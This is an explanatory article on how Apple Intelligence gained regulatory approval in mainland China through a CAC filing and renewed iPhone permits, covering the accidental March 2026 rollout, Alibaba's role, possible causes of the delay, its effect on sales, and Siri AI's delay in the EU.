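The CAC published Apple's filing on 15 July 2026, seventeen months after reports that Apple and Alibaba had submitted features for approval. It gave no reason for the timing. Unnamed sources had blamed US-China trade tension, but Samsung and five Chinese phone makers appeared on the same list, which suggests that the regulator was slow with on-device AI in general. Apple also needed renewed permits for the phones, which it received in late September.

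### From submission to filing

The Financial Times published the first detailed account of the delay in June 2025. According to iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that geopolitical uncertainty was holding up several products at the CAC that Apple and Alibaba had developed together. One source said that deals involving American companies were taking longer to review, particularly in sensitive fields such as AI. These deals also needed final clearance from the State Council, China's cabinet, which was involved in the trade talks with Washington. The CAC had approved more than 300 domestic models by then.

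In May 2025, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple Intelligence features might arrive in China in two waves, first with iOS 18.6 and then with iOS 26 that autumn, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China*. The features did not arrive with either release. By November, he thought it was impossible to give a date, according to Huanqiu's *Apple Intelligence 在中国市场的发布日期无法确定* (2025).

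For a few hours on 30 March 2026 (31 March in China), some mainland iPhones offered Apple Intelligence by mistake. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or later running iOS 26.4 found a new "Apple Intelligence and Siri" settings entry and could turn on translation, writing tools, photo clean-up and other features, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Apple soon removed the entry and cut off people who had already downloaded the model. It blamed a software glitch and said a real launch would depend on regulatory approval.

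You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer in Shanghai, thought Apple might have broken the rules on security assessments, algorithm filings and data protection. *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn't Supposed to)* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes his view that pushing the features to users before completing these steps exposed Apple to administrative penalties, even though it withdrew them quickly. The mistake did not block Apple's application, and the CAC published the filing three and a half months later.

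That announcement, 网信中国's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), consists of one sentence and a list of seven services. The sentence names only Apple's service. *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (李, 2026) identifies the filer as Apple Technology Development (Shanghai). The list ties each service to one phone brand: Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo or ZTE.

The successful application may have been newer than the one reported in February 2025. *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (Ma, 2026) gives Apple's filing number, which contains the digits 20250616. These digits are probably a date, since the numbers for two Alibaba models contain 20230901 and 20241009. 16 June 2025 could be the day the Shanghai office accepted the application, as it is too early to be the day of approval. In that case, Apple applied, or applied again, less than two weeks after the Financial Times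 reported that the joint products had stalled, and the review took thirteen months, still much longer than the two to three months that companies usually waited for an algorithm filing in 2023.

### Why was one approval not enough?

A filing covers an AI service, while a network access permit covers a model of phone. The permits for Apple's existing iPhones listed no AI models, so Apple needed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to renew them. The ministry's records, published on 14 October 2026, show that it renewed the iPhone Duo's permit on 29 September and added the filing numbers of three AI models, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. The ministry also renewed permits that day for phones from the iPhone 15 Pro to the iPhone 18 Pro, according to *아이폰 접속 허가에 알리바바 큐원 올랐다* (송, 2026).

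| Permission | Given by | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of Qwen | CAC | Alibaba's language model | Probably 2023 |
| Filing of Tongyi Wanxiang | CAC | Alibaba's image generator | Probably 2024 |
| Filing of Apple Intelligence | CAC | Apple's service on iPhones | Published 15 July 2026 |
| Renewed network access permits | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Individual iPhone models with the three AI models | 29 September 2026 |
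| Extension of Apple's filing | Announced by the Shanghai internet regulator | The same service on Apple tablets and laptops | Announced 9 November 2026 |

The permits added permission to use Alibaba's models on these iPhones. Some headlines, including Tate (2026), *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, described them as approval of Alibaba's technology. If the digits in the filing numbers are dates, Alibaba had started that process for both models long before.

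The permits also help explain why mainland iPhones still had no Apple Intelligence when Apple released iOS 27 on 15 September, two months after the filing. The Chinese release notes did not mention the feature, according to 中华网's *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026). The ministry renewed the permits two weeks later.

On 15 October Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had won approval and that a beta would follow later that month. Developers received it on 4 November. Either the ministry or Apple may have caused the eleven-week gap between the July filing and the renewed permits, since Apple may not have applied for the permits straight away. Apple probably spent the five weeks between the permits and the beta on preparation.

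Alibaba announced its part in the project on 31 October. According to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), the company promised not to train its models on users' requests or the answers they receive, which Apple had not settled in its own announcement. The promise, as Xinhua reports it, does not limit how long Alibaba may keep those requests and answers.

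On 9 November the Shanghai internet regulator announced the extension of Apple's filing to tablets and laptops, Yicai reported. Read literally, the notice covers neither desktop Macs nor the Vision Pro. On 2 December, MacDailyNews still described the iPad and Mac as awaiting regulatory approval. Either that description was out of date or Apple needs further permission for those devices.

The iPhone release was close by then. Apple sent developers the third beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December, and the public version was due the same month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). After the launch, Apple will also need the authorities' approval for updates to the AI models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*.

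### Did trade tension hold Apple back?

The political explanation rests mainly on the Financial Times' two sources, but it fits the circumstances of mid-2025. President Trump had just threatened Apple and Samsung with a tariff of at least 25% on devices made outside the United States. American officials disliked the Alibaba deal, although the Commerce Department had no legal means of blocking it. Withholding an approval that Apple badly wanted would have given Beijing leverage in trade talks.

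The July list suggests that the CAC did not delay Apple alone. Caixin reported that none of Apple's Chinese rivals had obtained an on-device filing earlier, as would be expected if only Apple had been held up. Huawei, which is under heavy US trade restrictions, and Samsung, a South Korean company, got their filings on the same day as Apple.

A more ordinary explanation is that the CAC was not ready to assess this kind of product. The national safety standard did not cover devices until November 2025, so before then phone makers had no official description of the security module their phones would need. The CAC could have approved a model without that description, but officials may well have preferred to wait for the standard and then deal with the phone makers together. That would explain much of the delay up to late 2025 and part of the following eight months, when companies had to build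 the module and go through testing.

Chinese phone makers did not wait, which is a serious problem for this explanation. Vivo launched a folding phone with on-device generative AI in March 2024, as Zhu (2024) reported in *Smartphone brands embrace artificial intelligence to remain on trend*. Huawei's phones had AI tools that year too, according to Business Recorder. Xiaomi and Oppo had introduced generative AI features before the July 2026 approval, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*.

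They may have relied on filings for their cloud services, with the CAC treating a smaller model on the phone as part of the same service. Or the regulator may have tolerated on-device features until it had rules for them. Apple was in a weaker position either way, because it had no filed cloud model of its own in China and, as an American company whose plans needed State Council clearance, had little reason to expect leniency.

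Apple's application was also unusual. *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) reports that Apple could become the first foreign company allowed to operate its own proprietary model in China. Samsung is not necessarily a precedent, because it has used Chinese developers' models. A regulator examining a foreign company's own model for the first time might well take longer, even if no one told it to delay.

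Politics could still have decided the date for all seven companies. For example, the CAC might have held back the Chinese companies' filings until the State Council was willing to clear Apple's, so that it could present them as one batch. No source reports this, but the shared date does not rule it out. On the available evidence, the lack of a procedure explains the timing of the filings better than trade tension does, though trade tension may explain why Apple had to wait for a filing while its rivals were already selling AI phones.

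### Was the software ready?

After the accidental release, Gurman wrote that the Chinese version had been "ready to go for months" and lacked only approval. Officials test a model before they accept a filing, so the Chinese version must have worked to some degree much earlier.

The version that appeared in March differed from the one now in beta. It seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search, which is blocked in mainland China, while the current version uses Baidu by default. Users also said the March version included Image Playground, which Apple has reportedly left out of the December release. When they asked which model they were using, the response identified it as part of Baidu's Ernie family, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often give wrong answers about their own origins.

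A mistake by Apple could have activated a mixture of mainland and international components, so Google's presence does not prove that Apple had failed to build a replacement. But Reuters did not report that Apple had trained a model for China until August, the same month that the text describing the local security mechanism appeared in a beta. Gurman was probably right that Apple had a working version in March, but Apple seems to have kept changing it. Apple may have made some of those changes to meet conditions of approval rather than to complete unfinished work.

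### What did the delay cost Apple?

Apple probably lost some iPhone sales, but the figures do not show how many. The missing features are unlikely to be the main cause of its weak 2024 in China, though many analysts blamed them. Apple Intelligence reached the United States only in autumn 2024 and Europe in spring 2025, according to Heise's *Apple Intelligence: False start in China*, so for most of 2024 Apple was selling iPhones without these features everywhere. Chinese rivals with AI phones may have taken customers from Apple, but faster approval in China could not have helped before the features were released elsewhere.

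The delay could have done more damage from the last quarter of 2024. Apple's revenue in Greater China fell in that quarter, and its share of the Chinese smartphone market declined in the first quarter of 2025, according to the IDC figures that iClarified cites. Revenue is only a rough guide to mainland China, because the Greater China segment also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Cook's comparison of China with markets that had Apple Intelligence can't separate the effect of the missing software from the effect of strong competition. In China, Apple also faced a resurgent Huawei, which was winning customers with new phones as well as AI features.

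Apple's shipments in China then grew strongly in the second quarter of 2026 without the AI features, so other causes must have mattered as well. Price cuts, subsidies, the appeal of a particular iPhone or a rival's supply problems could each affect shipments more than the AI features from one year to the next. Growth might have been higher with the features, but a single growth rate isn't enough to tell.

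Sales after the December release will offer a better test, but the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, reached the market shortly before that release. If mainland sales jump in early 2027, buyers may be responding to the new phone rather than the AI.

### Siri AI in the European Union

iPhone users in mainland China do not have Siri AI. It was also missing from iPhones and iPads in the European Union in mid-October 2026, as Luis A. (2026) noted in *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años*.

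Apple blames the delay of Siri AI in the EU on the bloc's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors a fairer chance. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that regulators' reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants use the same features more safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it. Apple says the European Commission rejected this and all its other proposals. Apple has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, since the same access would help Siri's competitors.

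China requires a company to complete a filing before it offers the service at all. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires no equivalent approval for a new assistant, so Apple could release Siri AI there if it accepted the obligation to open its system to rivals. Apple has decided not to release it on those terms. Europeans can still use Siri AI on a Mac, and their iPhones have had the basic Apple Intelligence features since 2025.
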